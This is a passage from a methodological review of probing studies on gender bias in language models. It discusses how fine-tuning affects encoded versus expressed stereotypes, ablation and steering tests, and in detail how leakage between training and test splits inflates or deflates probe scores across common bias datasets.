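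The paper is also inconsistent about which hidden state the probes used. It came from the appended answer according to the appendix, but from tokens in the reasoning according to the main text. A more informative test would use a hidden state from before both the reasoning and the answer, and subjects that were not in the probe's training data.

In their appendix, Pearman and colleagues report a split of 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, but not how they assigned questions to the three parts. They warn that leakage may have inflated their scores, without saying where it might have come from. One possible source is SocioEconomicQA, which combines questions about money with pairs of gendered terms. A random split could put "Who consistently misses bill payments?" in the training data with one pair and in the test data with another.

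The models' answers are better evidence of bias than the probes. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, Llama-8B picked the stereotyped answer 40% of the time and the anti-stereotyped one 17% of the time. With reasoning, the figures were 15% and 9%, though Pearman and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included some of these benchmarks.

### Occupations before and after fine-tuning

In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by probing neutral prompts before the model had written anything. The prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse", combined 14 professions with six neutral descriptions of a person. They gave the same prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, recorded the last token's hidden state, and let each model continue the text. This allowed them to measure both what each model encodes and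 what it writes for the same prompts.

For the written text, they generated 60 continuations per profession and had a larger model label each person as female, male or neutral, going only by explicit signs such as pronouns. A profession's bias score is

bias(e) = (F − M) / (F + M + N)

where F, M and N are the numbers of female, male and neutral continuations for profession e. The score is 1 if every continuation is about a woman and −1 if every one is about a man. They then calculated how much the professions differ from each other:

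polarisation = average over e of |bias(e) − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

where μ is the mean bias score over all professions. If a model always wrote about women for half the professions and about men for the other half, polarisation would be 1. If it wrote about men for all of them, polarisation would be 0. The measure thus captures stereotypes about particular jobs and ignores a general habit of writing about men.

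Bouchouchi and colleagues measured what the model encodes by computing a gender direction from word pairs and projecting each profession's hidden state onto it. The encoded polarisation is the standard deviation of these projections across professions, divided by the average length of the hidden states. As a baseline, they repeated the calculation with 200 random directions at every layer and counted a score as significant if it fell outside the middle 95% of the random scores. They computed the gender direction without using any professions, so the probe had no profession labels to memorise.

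In Llama, "nurse" and "librarian" leaned strongly female, and "electrician" and "programmer" leaned strongly male. Encoded polarisation was well above the random range for professions and sports. It stayed close to that range for diseases and other subjects with no obvious link to gender, as one would expect if the direction measures gender. The generated text showed the same pattern, and continuations about nurses and secretaries were almost all female.

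The researchers then fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias. Bias in their written output fell steeply. For example, Llama's score for "electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17. Encoded polarisation fell less and remained above the random range. The fine-tuned model's hidden states still ranked the professions much as the original model's output had.

Bouchouchi and colleagues also prompted the fine-tuned models to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, reflecting the gender roles of the time. The bias scores returned to their original level or rose above it. This shows that the models still encoded the stereotypes. It is weaker evidence of a hidden tendency to apply them, because a model without that tendency could follow the same instruction using historical information from its training.

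Testing the model on different tasks is more revealing because these tasks don't ask for stereotypes. The researchers had Llama write short reading exercises for English learners and bedtime stories about people in the same professions. Fine-tuning cut polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 in the reading exercises but did not reduce it in the stories, so checking only the exercises would have made the problem look largely solved.

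### Does the model use what the probe finds?

All of this is still correlation. A model's hidden states and its output could rank the professions in the same order even if the output depended on some other part of the hidden states. To test whether Llama uses the gender direction, Bouchouchi and colleagues removed it while the model was writing. At every layer and token, they replaced the hidden state h with

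h − (h · g) g

where g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. The new vector has no component along g but is otherwise unchanged. Polarisation for professions dropped from 0.44 to 0.08, about the level that fine-tuning had achieved. When they did the same to the fine-tuned model with the 1950s instruction, it dropped from 0.39 to 0.11.

The model therefore needs this direction, or something close to it, to write about professions in a gendered way. It is less clear how much of this effect comes from the stereotype, because the same direction also encodes stated gender. Removing it everywhere may keep the model from choosing "he" or "she" at all, and a set of entirely neutral texts gets the same polarisation score as an even mix of women and men. A more precise experiment would remove the direction only at the word "electrician", so that the model could still represent gender in the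 text it then writes. Bouchouchi and colleagues also don't report the effect of removing a random direction, which would show how much of the drop comes from disturbing the model.

In their work on images, Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction from the hidden states for the picture at a single middle layer, and the models' forced guesses shifted away from "female" for four occupations. For nurses, 30% of the guesses were still female, which suggests that other layers or directions also carry gender information. Adding the female direction had the opposite effect. A random change of the same size had neither effect, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

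Researchers can also push a model along a direction to see whether its answers change, which is called steering. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked models to guess whether the user's name was Luna or Max, and the guesses shifted with the strength of the push along the gender direction. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) found a gender vector without labeled data by weighting prompts according to the model's own output probabilities. They then used the vector to reduce gender bias in the model's predictions. Gender could also affect a model's behaviour indirectly, through its representation of the user's expertise. When Fuentes and Mueller steered that representation, the model's behaviour changed in both question answering and a hiring task.

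Steering shows that a large enough change along a direction can influence the output, but not that the direction normally varies enough to matter. To test whether it does, one has to change the input and look at the output. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave GPT-5 a note, of the kind a chatbot's memory feature might store, that the user does a certain sport. They then asked whether a stereotypically male or a stereotypically female job would suit the user better. With a male-associated sport, GPT-5 recommended the male job in 82.7% of cases, at least 20 percentage points more often than with a female-associated sport. (The paper's text and a figure caption disagree about what the percentage for female-associated sports counts, so the gap may be larger.) When users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more context.

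GPT-5 is a closed model, so nobody outside OpenAI could probe its hidden states during this test. A user's sport also reveals more than their likely gender, so a model that inferred nothing about gender might still reasonably recommend a more physical job to a boxer than to a dancer. First names are a cleaner test because they reveal less of this other information. When the memory contained only a name, GPT-OSS suggested dance and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and powerlifting and taekwondo more than twice as often to users with male-sounding names.

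Names don't always affect a model's output, however. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on prompts that ended with a woman's or a man's name as a sign-off. The name had no effect on the output, although a linear probe could recover its gender from the hidden states with a score of 0.717, where 0.5 is chance. The prompt's writing style did affect the output, and probes recovered the style with a score above 0.975. The probes used the average of all the tokens' hidden states, to which a single name contributes little, so the 0.717 score may understate how clearly the model encoded the name's gender.

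### Why earlier studies found weak links

Researchers tried to connect internal bias with behaviour before they had probes of this kind for large models. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They measured internal bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which can show, for example, whether male words lie closer to career words and female words closer to family words. They increased or decreased the bias in the embeddings, built hundreds of systems on top of them, and checked whether the systems' errors changed accordingly.

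Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no consistent relationship between WEAT scores, which measure bias in word embeddings, and bias in applications. The link was clearest in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. In that task, the two measures had a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings and no significant correlation for fastText embeddings. For gender bias in detecting Spanish hate speech, the measures had no positive correlation under any condition. The researchers advised developers to test applications directly instead of relying on WEAT.

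Part of the problem was that the two measurements often concerned different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists drawn from the data used to measure the systems' errors. The correlation was then moderate to high for coreference, but there was still little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) tested an internal measure that correlated strongly with behaviour when both used the same dataset. When the internal measure was computed on a different dataset, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour (r² = 0.025).

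Bouchouchi and colleagues likewise suggest that they found a strong correlation where others had not because they used identical prompts for both measures. That is probably part of the reason, but they also asked a different question. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared many versions of a system to see whether those with more internal bias behaved worse, whereas Bouchouchi and colleagues compared professions within a single model. Both findings can be true, because fine-tuning can shrink the gap between nurses and electricians in the output while leaving their order in the hidden states almost unchanged. In Bouchouchi and colleagues' experiment, the change in Llama's encoded polarisation after fine-tuning would have understated the change in its output.

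Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, used probes to compare versions of one model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for two tasks, using several methods to remove bias from the training data. Then they measured how easily a probe could extract gender, using the same compression score as Zakizadeh and Pilehvar.

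For coreference, the probe had to predict the gender stereotypically associated with a profession from the hidden state for the profession's name, with the pronouns in the sentence masked. A probe could easily have memorised the few professions, so Orgad and colleagues introduced them gradually, testing the probe in each new block on some it had not been trained on. Under this stricter test, compression for the original RoBERTa was only 0.96, which means that the probe did not help compress the labels. After fine-tuning for coreference, compression was 1.98. On biographies, where the label was the gender of the person described, the original model's compression was 10.12.

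RoBERTa may still have had stereotypes despite the low figure of 0.96, because a probe trained on only a handful of professions can miss a pattern that is there. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes did not have this problem, because they learned the gender direction from many explicit statements before being applied to occupations.

Across the fine-tuned coreference models, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in how much better a model did on sentences that fit the stereotype than on sentences that went against it. The relationship was weak in the other task, predicting occupations from biographies. Compression accounted for less than 5% of the variation in one measure of bias there, the correlation between a profession's share of women and how much better the model recognised that profession from women's biographies than from men's.

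Orgad and colleagues then looked for the cause in the classification layer, the last step that turns hidden states into an occupation. Training on a dataset with equal numbers of women and men in each profession had lowered the bias measure from 0.76 to 0.32 but had barely changed compression. When they froze this model's hidden states and retrained only the classification layer on the original, unbalanced data, the bias measure rose to 0.70. When they instead left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a classification layer on the balanced data, the bias measure was 0.15.

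The same hidden states can therefore produce more or less biased predictions, depending on the classification layer applied to them. After retraining, compression accounted for 30% of the variation in the bias measure, up from less than 5%. Here the probe was a better indicator of how a new classifier might use the hidden states than of how the existing one was using them. A developer who takes over a "debiased" model and trains a new classification layer on ordinary data could bring the bias back without noticing.

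## How does leakage between training and test data change a probe's score?

Leakage usually raises a probe's score, but it can also push the score below chance. Both effects occur because the probe memorizes the labels of particular training rows and is then tested on rows that closely resemble them.

### Why a linear probe can memorise

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points into two classes. Suppose there are p points, each described by N numbers. Each point can have either of two labels, so there are 2^p possible labellings. A boundary that passes through the origin can separate this many of them:

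C(p, N) = 2 Σ (p − 1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to N − 1

The points must be in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the existing points produces two new ones if a boundary that separates them can pass through the new point, because tilting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Otherwise it produces only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one of its N degrees of freedom, so C(p, N − 1) of the old labellings produce two new ones. This gives C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and working back to a single point gives the formula.

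A linear probe also has the constant b, which lets its boundary lie away from the origin and acts as one extra coordinate. For points on a sheet of paper, N is therefore 3. A straight line can separate three points in all eight possible labellings, as long as the points don't lie on one line. For the four corners of a square, it can separate 14 of the 16 labellings. In the other two, one pair of diagonally opposite corners has one label and the other pair has the other label.

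When p is no larger than N, the sum includes every term of the binomial expansion and C(p, N) equals 2^p, so a boundary exists for every possible labelling. The hidden states of many models with seven or eight billion parameters have 4,096 numbers. A linear probe on such a model can fit any of the 2^900 labellings of 900 sentences (a number with 271 digits), including one chosen by coin toss. BERT-base has only 768 numbers per hidden state, but a linear probe on it can still fit almost every labelling of 900 sentences. The share it can fit falls to one half only when there are twice as many sentences as dimensions, about 1,538 for BERT-base.

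Joining the hidden states of several layers further increases the number of features relative to the number of examples. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) had 24,576 features for each of 680 answers to school mathematics problems, and compressed them before fitting a probe.

Cover's result concerns whether a boundary exists, and training might not find one. In practice training comes close, as Hai and Li's near-perfect fit to mostly random labels showed. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) tracks training in a simulation with 500 rows and 500 random features, where each row's label came from a coin toss weighted by the row's features. Early in training, a logistic regression's estimated probabilities moved closer to the true ones. Later it memorised the outcomes of individual tosses, and its estimates got worse. So a probe can learn a real pattern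 and also memorise a good deal of detail, and its fit to the training rows doesn't show how much of each it has done.

### How a memorised label reaches a test row

Memorised detail is useless for test rows that have no siblings in the training data. It acts as noise there and tends to lower the score. With siblings it is different. Let h be a training row and h′ a sibling in the test set. The probe's score for the sibling is

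w · h′ + b = (w · h + b) + w · (h′ − h)

A probe's score for a test row can be split into the score it learned to give a similar training row and the change in score caused by the difference between the two rows' hidden states. If the hidden states are close, this change is usually small, and the probe gives the test row the label it memorised for the training row.

Different sentences can produce identical hidden states. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Döll, Döhring and Müller, 2024) uses 20 templates, each filled with 45 occupations, to test which pronouns chatbots choose. One template begins "The ... received compliments" and another "The ... has been working". In a model that processes text from left to right, the hidden state for "nurse" depends only on the words "The nurse", so it is the same vector in both sentences. If a researcher probed that token and split the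 sentences at random, the test set would contain exact copies of training rows.

A row taken from the end of the sentence would differ between templates, but it could still reveal which occupation the sentence mentioned. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) points out that a word's hidden states strongly encode the word's identity in any context, so a probe can learn to recognise the word and memorise its label. It also cites an experiment in which Bisazza and Tump randomly assigned words a meaningless feature. A probe predicted this feature accurately when the same words occurred in the training and test data.

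The effect on the score is a weighted average:

measured accuracy = q × (accuracy on rows with a sibling in training) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on new rows)

Here q is the share of test rows that have a sibling in the training data. A researcher who wants to know what the model encodes needs the probe's accuracy on test rows without a sibling there. The measured accuracy equals this only if q is zero or the probe is equally accurate on both kinds of rows.

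Under a random split, q rises quickly with the size of the sibling groups. If a share t of the rows goes into training and each group has k rows, q is about 1 − (1 − t)^(k − 1). For an 80/20 split this gives:

| Rows per group | Test rows with a sibling in training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 5 | 99.8% |
| 20 | practically 100% |

Five-fold cross-validation gives the same values, because it also trains on 80% of the rows each time.

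A fair comparison of the two accuracies has to account for word frequency. In ordinary text, words that appear in both training and test data are mostly common, while new words are mostly rare, and rare words may be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to memory. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* controls for this by randomly splitting the training sentences into two halves and training the probe on only one. It then compares the probe's accuracy on test words that occur only in that half with its accuracy on test words that occur only in the other half, so chance alone decides which words are new to the probe.

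With fixed word vectors and 50 training sentences, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 98.5% on words seen in training and 74.3% on new words. The gap was much smaller for hidden states that depend on context. The method provides little evidence about frequent words, because a word that occurs in k training sentences has only about a (1/2)^k chance of falling entirely in a given half, so in English it would almost never test "she" or "he".

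### A worked example with occupations

Suppose a researcher takes a dataset the size of the one Döll and colleagues used, with 45 occupations in 20 templates, and removes the pronouns from all 900 sentences. She labels each sentence female or male according to whether women or men do the job more often, then randomly assigns 720 sentences to training and 180 to testing. The chance that all 20 sentences about one occupation end up in the test set is far below one in a billion. So every occupation in the test set also appears in training, and q is 1.

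Now suppose the probe labels 98% of sentences correctly when the occupation appeared in its training data and 60% when it didn't. The researcher will report an accuracy of 98%, but she could expect only 60% on an occupation outside her list.

Analyzing the 0.98 further would not reveal the problem. When q is 1, the formula no longer depends on the accuracy on new rows, so the reported score would be the same whether the probe guessed at new occupations or classified them perfectly. She has to test the probe on occupations that she left out of training entirely.

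In a dataset where most occupations occur only once, q would be lower. At q = 0.3, the same probe would score 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.71. Here the researcher could still find the accuracy on new rows by scoring those rows separately or by solving the formula for it.

The gap between 0.98 and 0.60 is large but plausible. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier probe for whether one word names a category that includes another, as "bird" includes "robin". Its accuracy was below 0.60 when both words were new and above 0.90 when one of them had appeared in the training data. Sibling rows can therefore inflate a probe's accuracy even if they share only one word.

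Occupations with a nearly even gender split can help reveal memorisation. In the US figures that Döll and colleagues used, women make up 50.8% of bartenders and 48.5% of photographers. A rule based on the majority would label bartenders female and photographers male, but a language model is unlikely to represent such a small difference. If a probe labels many of these occupations correctly, it has probably memorised them.

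One of Hai and Li's experiments may have the same weakness as the invented example. They tested their marker-trained probe on gender-free sentences about 16 occupations, and they also trained a second probe directly on the stereotype labels of those sentences. The second probe reached an AUC of 1.000 in all six models, and they conclude that the models fully encode the stereotype in a linear form. They used grouped cross-validation, but in the rest of their paper a group is one occupation in one of five templates. If they used the same groups here, nearly every test sentence was about an occupation that also appeared in the training data.

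A linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 16 occupations, so it might have reached 1.000 even if Hai and Li had shuffled the labels among the occupations. The marker-trained probe's lower scores are more trustworthy evidence.

### When siblings have opposite labels

The two sentences in a counterfactual pair, such as the same sentence with "he" and with "she", are nearly identical but have opposite labels. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a probe that memorises the training sentence's label and applies it to the test sentence gets the test sentence wrong.

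Under a random 80/20 split, about 80% of the test rows from such pairs have their partner in training. Suppose the probe is right for only 15% of these rows and for 60% of the rows whose partner is not in training. Its overall accuracy will be 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.24, far below the 0.50 expected by chance. The probe has picked up a real signal, as the 60% shows, but the split lowers its overall accuracy so much that the signal can't be seen in the score.

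The next table compares this case with the occupation example. In both, the accuracy on new rows is 0.60.

| q | Siblings share a label (0.98 on seen rows) | Siblings have opposite labels (0.15 on seen rows) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.15 |

A score near 0.50 is more misleading than a score of 0.24, which at least looks suspicious. If the labels were opposite and q were about 0.22, the accuracy would be exactly 0.50, and a researcher would conclude that the model doesn't encode the label at all.

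This effect occurred in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), which trained a probe to tell whether a person had preferred a chatbot's reply to an alternative. The two replies in each pair followed the same conversation and had opposite labels. In the first version of the paper, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data, and the probe was right 21.75% of the time. After a correction that kept each pair together, it was right 54.9% of the time. If the probe's original accuracy on test replies without a partner in the training data was between 50% and 55%, the formula gives an accuracy of only 10 to 12% on the others.

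In the first version, Kirin concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, because the probe scored low on single replies while another probe did well on comparisons. The corrected paper withdraws that evidence.

Opposite labels do not reduce accuracy when the probe has learned a strong signal. For stated gender, the difference h′ − h between the "woman" and "man" versions of a sentence lies largely along the gender direction. A probe that has learned this direction gives the two versions very different scores, and the term w · (h′ − h) corrects for whatever it memorised about the rest of the sentence. Accuracy can fall below chance when the signal is weak or hard for a linear probe to read.

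Splitting sibling sentences between training and test data doesn't change a probe's score on average if their labels are unrelated, because remembering one label doesn't help the probe predict the other. Hai and Li's neutral sentences, for example, were labeled at random, which may partly explain why the choice of split made little difference in their data.

In the extreme case where a probe only copies the label of a training sibling, its accuracy on seen rows equals the share of sibling pairs with matching labels. That share is 100% for sentences about the same occupation with stereotype labels, 0% for counterfactual pairs labeled by stated gender, and about 50% for random labels. Leakage between the same sentences can therefore be harmless for one probe and harmful for another. For example, a template shared by sentences about different occupations barely affects the score of a probe for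 stereotype labels, because the template doesn't predict the label, but it may greatly affect the score of a probe that predicts the model's own answer.

The rule about opposite labels has one exception. Kirin's other probe used the difference Δ between the hidden states for the preferred and rejected replies. Each pair supplied two rows, Δ with one label and −Δ with the other. Because w · (−Δ) = −(w · Δ), a probe without a constant term that classifies one row correctly must also classify the other correctly. Splitting these rows at random therefore raises the score, even though their labels are opposite. The same would happen if a researcher subtracted the hidden states of "he" sentences from those of "she" sentences and included both orders in the data.

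### Other ways for test information to reach the probe

#### Several rows from one text

Some probes treat every token as a separate row. A biography of 60 tokens then provides 60 rows with the same gender label, and a random split by row will put some in the training data and others in the test data. The biography's hidden states reflect the particular places, employers and degrees it mentions, so the probe can learn to recognise the biography instead of the gender.

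Holding out words does not fully solve this problem, because the hidden states of neighbouring words can carry information about the held-out words. Suppose a researcher removes every row for "nurse" from the training data but keeps a row containing BERT's hidden state for "friend" in "My friend is a nurse". If that row is labeled female, the probe may still learn something about nurses. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* raises this concern about an earlier method that held out words but kept their sentences.

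Leakage can also occur when several answers to the same prompt are divided between training and test data. In the study of mathematics and logic questions, Kirin sampled four answers to each question and kept them on the same side of the split. Earlier versions of that work split some rows at random, which inflated the results. Anyone who probed the 60 continuations that Bouchouchi and colleagues generated for each profession would face the same problem.

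Researchers can also cause leakage by accident when they balance a dataset. If they duplicate the rows with a rare label before splitting the data, exact copies can end up in both the training and test sets. Pearman and colleagues had very few stereotyped answers from some of their models. Instead of duplicating rows, they gave the rare labels more weight during training, which creates no copies.

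#### Preprocessing on all rows

If researchers standardise the coordinates or calculate principal components using the whole dataset, the test rows influence the probe's inputs. The effect of standardising is normally small, because it doesn't use the labels and the test rows are only a small part of the data. The effect of principal components can be larger when there are few rows and many dimensions. Components calculated using the test rows will describe those rows better than they would describe new ones. In the preference study, Kirin calculated the components from the training pairs only.

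Preprocessing that uses the labels can inflate a probe's score far more than preprocessing that doesn't. Suppose a researcher has 200 rows and looks for "gender neurons" by picking the 20 coordinates, out of 4,096, that differ most between female and male rows. She includes the test rows when she picks. Even if the coordinates were all independent noise, some would differ between the classes by chance, and the 20 she picked would differ in the test rows as well as in the training rows. A linear probe on those 20 coordinates would score around 80% on the test set, even though they contain no information about gender. If she picked the coordinates using only the training rows, the probe would score about 50%.

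#### Choosing the best layer on the test data

Reporting the best layer's test score inflates a probe's accuracy by an amount that depends on the number of layers and test rows. If a model has 32 layers, none of which encodes the label, and the test set has 200 balanced rows, each layer's accuracy will vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or 0.035. The largest of 32 independent values from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer will score about 0.57.

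AUC behaves in the same way. Hai and Li give its variance, when there is nothing to find, as

σ² = (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of test rows in the two classes. With 100 rows in each, the standard deviation is 0.041, and the best of 32 independent layers has an AUC of about 0.58.

Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their scores rise and fall together and the real inflation is smaller than it would be if the layers were independent. But researchers often also choose among other settings. With 32 layers, three ways of turning a sentence into one vector and five penalty strengths, there are 480 combinations. If they were all independent, the best would score about 0.61. The inflation shrinks as the test set grows, and with 1,000 rows the best of 32 layers would score only about 0.53.

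Keeping siblings together does not prevent this kind of leakage, which would occur even if all the rows were unrelated. Pearman and colleagues avoided it by choosing their layers without looking at the probes' scores, although they probed only four layers to limit computation. They picked two layers where attention to stereotyped or anti-stereotyped words was high, one where it was low and one at random, and reported the results for all four.

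### Which rows are siblings in common bias datasets

Many datasets that researchers use for bias probes were made for testing a model's answers, not for training. Near-copies of a question are useful in such a test because they show whether changing one word changes the answer. They become a problem when researchers split the questions into training and test sets for a probe.

#### BBQ

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, has more than 50,000 questions about 11 kinds of stereotype. The questions come from short scenes written as templates and filled in with different people. Each scene has two contexts, one ambiguous and one that settles the answer, and two questions, one about a negative trait and one about its opposite. The order in which the people are mentioned also varies. Questions from the same scene are siblings. The gender part that Pearman and colleagues used has 2,836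 ambiguous questions and as many with a clear answer, so it contains many siblings from each scene.

If the label is the model's own answer, versions of the same scene will often share a label. A model that says it can't judge one version will probably say the same about the others. But if a model always picks the woman, its answer counts as stereotyped when the question asks who was acting irrationally and as anti-stereotyped when it asks who was being sensible. Leakage could therefore raise a probe's score on one model and lower it on another, even with the same questions and split.

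#### CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet

CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in very few words, and Pearman and colleagues used the 262 pairs about gender. One pair differs in whether "he" or "she" addressed the shareholders as the company's CEO. StereoSet has about 17,000 examples written by crowd workers, each with a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped version. One example describes a new male coworker as "dominant" or "submissive". In both datasets, the two versions of an example are siblings. Different StereoSet examples about the same target word, such as "mother", are also siblings.

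Pearman and colleagues put the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of each sentence into one multiple-choice question, so no split between training and test data could separate them. If a researcher instead makes each version its own row, labeled stereotyped or anti-stereotyped, a split can separate two nearly identical sentences with opposite labels.

This label is also unusually hard for a linear probe. "He" fits the stereotype for a CEO but goes against it for a nurse, and the reverse is true for "she", so neither the pronoun nor the job predicts the label alone. If the four combinations are drawn as the corners of a square, matching labels sit diagonally opposite each other, and no straight line can separate the two labels. Unless the model has already combined the two words into something like "fits the stereotype", the probe can do little except memorize training examples. Accuracy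 below chance on a random split would then be unsurprising.

#### WinoBias

WinoBias tests whether a system relies on stereotypes when it works out whom a pronoun refers to. It has 3,160 sentences built from 40 occupations. A typical sentence contains two occupations and a pronoun, like the nurse and farmer sentence that Limisiewicz and Mareček used, so each occupation appears in an average of 158 sentences. If a probe predicts an occupation's stereotype label, all the sentences that contain it are siblings, and q is almost 1 under a random split. If the probe predicts the pronoun's gender, the closest sibling is the same sentence with the other pronoun, which has the opposite label.

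The second occupation makes the groups hard to separate. A sentence about a nurse and a farmer belongs with both the other nurse sentences and the other farmer sentences. Those sentences mention further occupations, so grouping all linked sentences would put most or all of the dataset into one group. To keep training and test occupations apart, a researcher has to discard the sentences that mention one of each, which is about a third of the sentences if she holds out a fifth of the occupations.

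Döll and colleagues wrote new sentences because WinoBias is public and chatbots may have trained on it. This protects against a language model having seen the test before, but not against leakage between a probe's training and test data. The 900 new sentences share 45 occupations and 20 templates, so they are as closely related to each other as the sentences in the older datasets.

#### Bias in Bios

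Bias in Bios collects biographies from the web and doesn't use templates or counterfactual pairs. Leakage is most likely when the training and test data both contain biographies of the same person, or staff profiles that one employer wrote to a fixed pattern. Biographies from the same occupation also share vocabulary, but that vocabulary is common to so many nurses or lawyers that it reveals little about any one of them.

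A linear probe on BERT-base has far too few weights to memorise hundreds of thousands of labels. If the researcher uses most of the dataset and takes one row from each biography, a random split probably distorts the probe's score very little. Distortion is more likely if she uses only a few hundred biographies, which the probe could memorise, or takes a row from every token.

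## How large is the effect of leakage where it has been measured?

When researchers scored the same kind of probe with a random split and a grouped split, the gap between the two scores varied widely across experiments. In some experiments, the choice of split made almost no difference. In one, a random split raised the AUC by as much as 0.22, and in another it lowered accuracy from 0.56 to 0.24. Most of these probes predicted something other than gender, so whether the results apply to bias probes depends on what caused the differences.

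### Probes for gender markers

Hai and Li trained bias probes for gender, race, religion and age on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, and scored each of the eight combinations of model and attribute twice on the same data. One round of cross-validation kept all sentences with the same context in the same fold, and the other assigned sentences to folds at random. On the mixed dataset, where most sentences are neutral and have random labels, the random split raised the AUC by at most 0.011. On the marked sentences, it changed the AUC by less than 0.0001.

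The 0.011 difference may be noise. In Hai and Li's main experiments, the AUC for these eight combinations had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across divisions of the data. If each score in the comparison was also an average over five divisions, the largest of the eight differences would be about 0.01 even if the type of split had no effect. The result for the marked sentences can't show whether leakage raises the score, because the probes already scored 1.000 on them with a grouped split.

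Hai and Li attribute the small effect to their design, in which every context occurs with both markers of a pair. Memorizing the label of one sentence about an accountant therefore doesn't help the probe classify the other sentences in that context.

In both splits, the same markers appear in the training and test sets, so a probe tested on "woman" had nearly always trained on "woman" in other sentences. The comparison therefore measures the effect of sharing contexts. It doesn't show how much the score would fall on markers the probe had never seen.

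Hai and Li do not extend the result to natural text, where contexts and labels may be related. Suppose a hospital's website has profiles of ten nurses, all written to the same pattern, and nine of the nurses are women. A probe that memorises the pattern from some of the profiles can label most of the others correctly without using any pronouns. Hai and Li therefore still recommend grouped splits as the default.

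### Questions about the same person

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured far larger effects in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They asked language models which of two scientists fitted a description, then trained classifiers to predict whether the model had answered correctly. The dataset contains several questions about the same person. One set for Llama-3.1-8B had 1,077 questions in 335 groups, or about three per group. With groups of that size, a random split leaves most test questions with another question from the same group in the training data.

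Tong and colleagues compared two classifiers. One is a small neural network that reads the hidden state of the model's answer at a middle layer. The other is a detector they designed, which blanks out short stretches of the question and records how the model's preference between the two scientists shifts. It then deletes the most influential stretch and repeats the procedure. A logistic regression makes the prediction from these shifts and a compressed version of some hidden states.

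The table gives each classifier's AUC with a grouped split, then with a random split. "Known" questions are those for which a separate test showed that the model had the relevant knowledge.

| Model | Questions | Neural network | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Known | 0.765 → 0.904 | 0.908 → 0.917 |
| Llama | All | 0.626 → 0.808 | 0.794 → 0.819 |
| Mistral | Known | 0.681 → 0.867 | 0.824 → 0.846 |
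| Mistral | All | 0.585 → 0.788 | 0.739 → 0.789 |
| Qwen | Known | 0.713 → 0.863 | 0.861 → 0.887 |
| Qwen | All | 0.565 → 0.783 | 0.720 → 0.768 |

The random split raised the neural network's AUC by 0.14 to 0.22 and the detector's by 0.01 to 0.05. Tong and colleagues suggest that a probe on hidden states can exploit patterns specific to a person. For instance, if a model has learned little about an obscure chemist, it will probably get several questions about her wrong. A probe that identifies the chemist can then predict those errors without detecting any feature that errors share in general.

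Leakage also changed which classifier looked better. With the grouped split, the detector beat the neural network by at least 0.14 in every row. With the random split, the two were nearly level in several rows, and the neural network was ahead for Mistral on the known questions and for Qwen on all questions.

Tong and colleagues point out that the evaluation procedure changed along with the split. The grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation, while the random ones come from single held-out test sets. Cross-validation pools the scores of five separately trained probes, which can lower the AUC because a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. But the detector's evaluation changed in much the same way, and its AUC rose by no more than 0.05, so the change of procedure probably accounts for only a small part of the neural network's gain.

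The paper also reports some numbers inconsistently. For Llama, the neural network's grouped AUC on the known questions is 0.730 in the text but 0.765 in the table, and on all questions it is 0.646 in the text but 0.626 in the table. The two sets of figures may come from different versions of the probe, which the paper elsewhere describes as linear. The text also states that the comparison was not completed for Mistral and Qwen, although the table includes both. The Llama results show a large increase whichever figures are right, but the other two models' results are less reliable.

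### Near-copies with opposite labels

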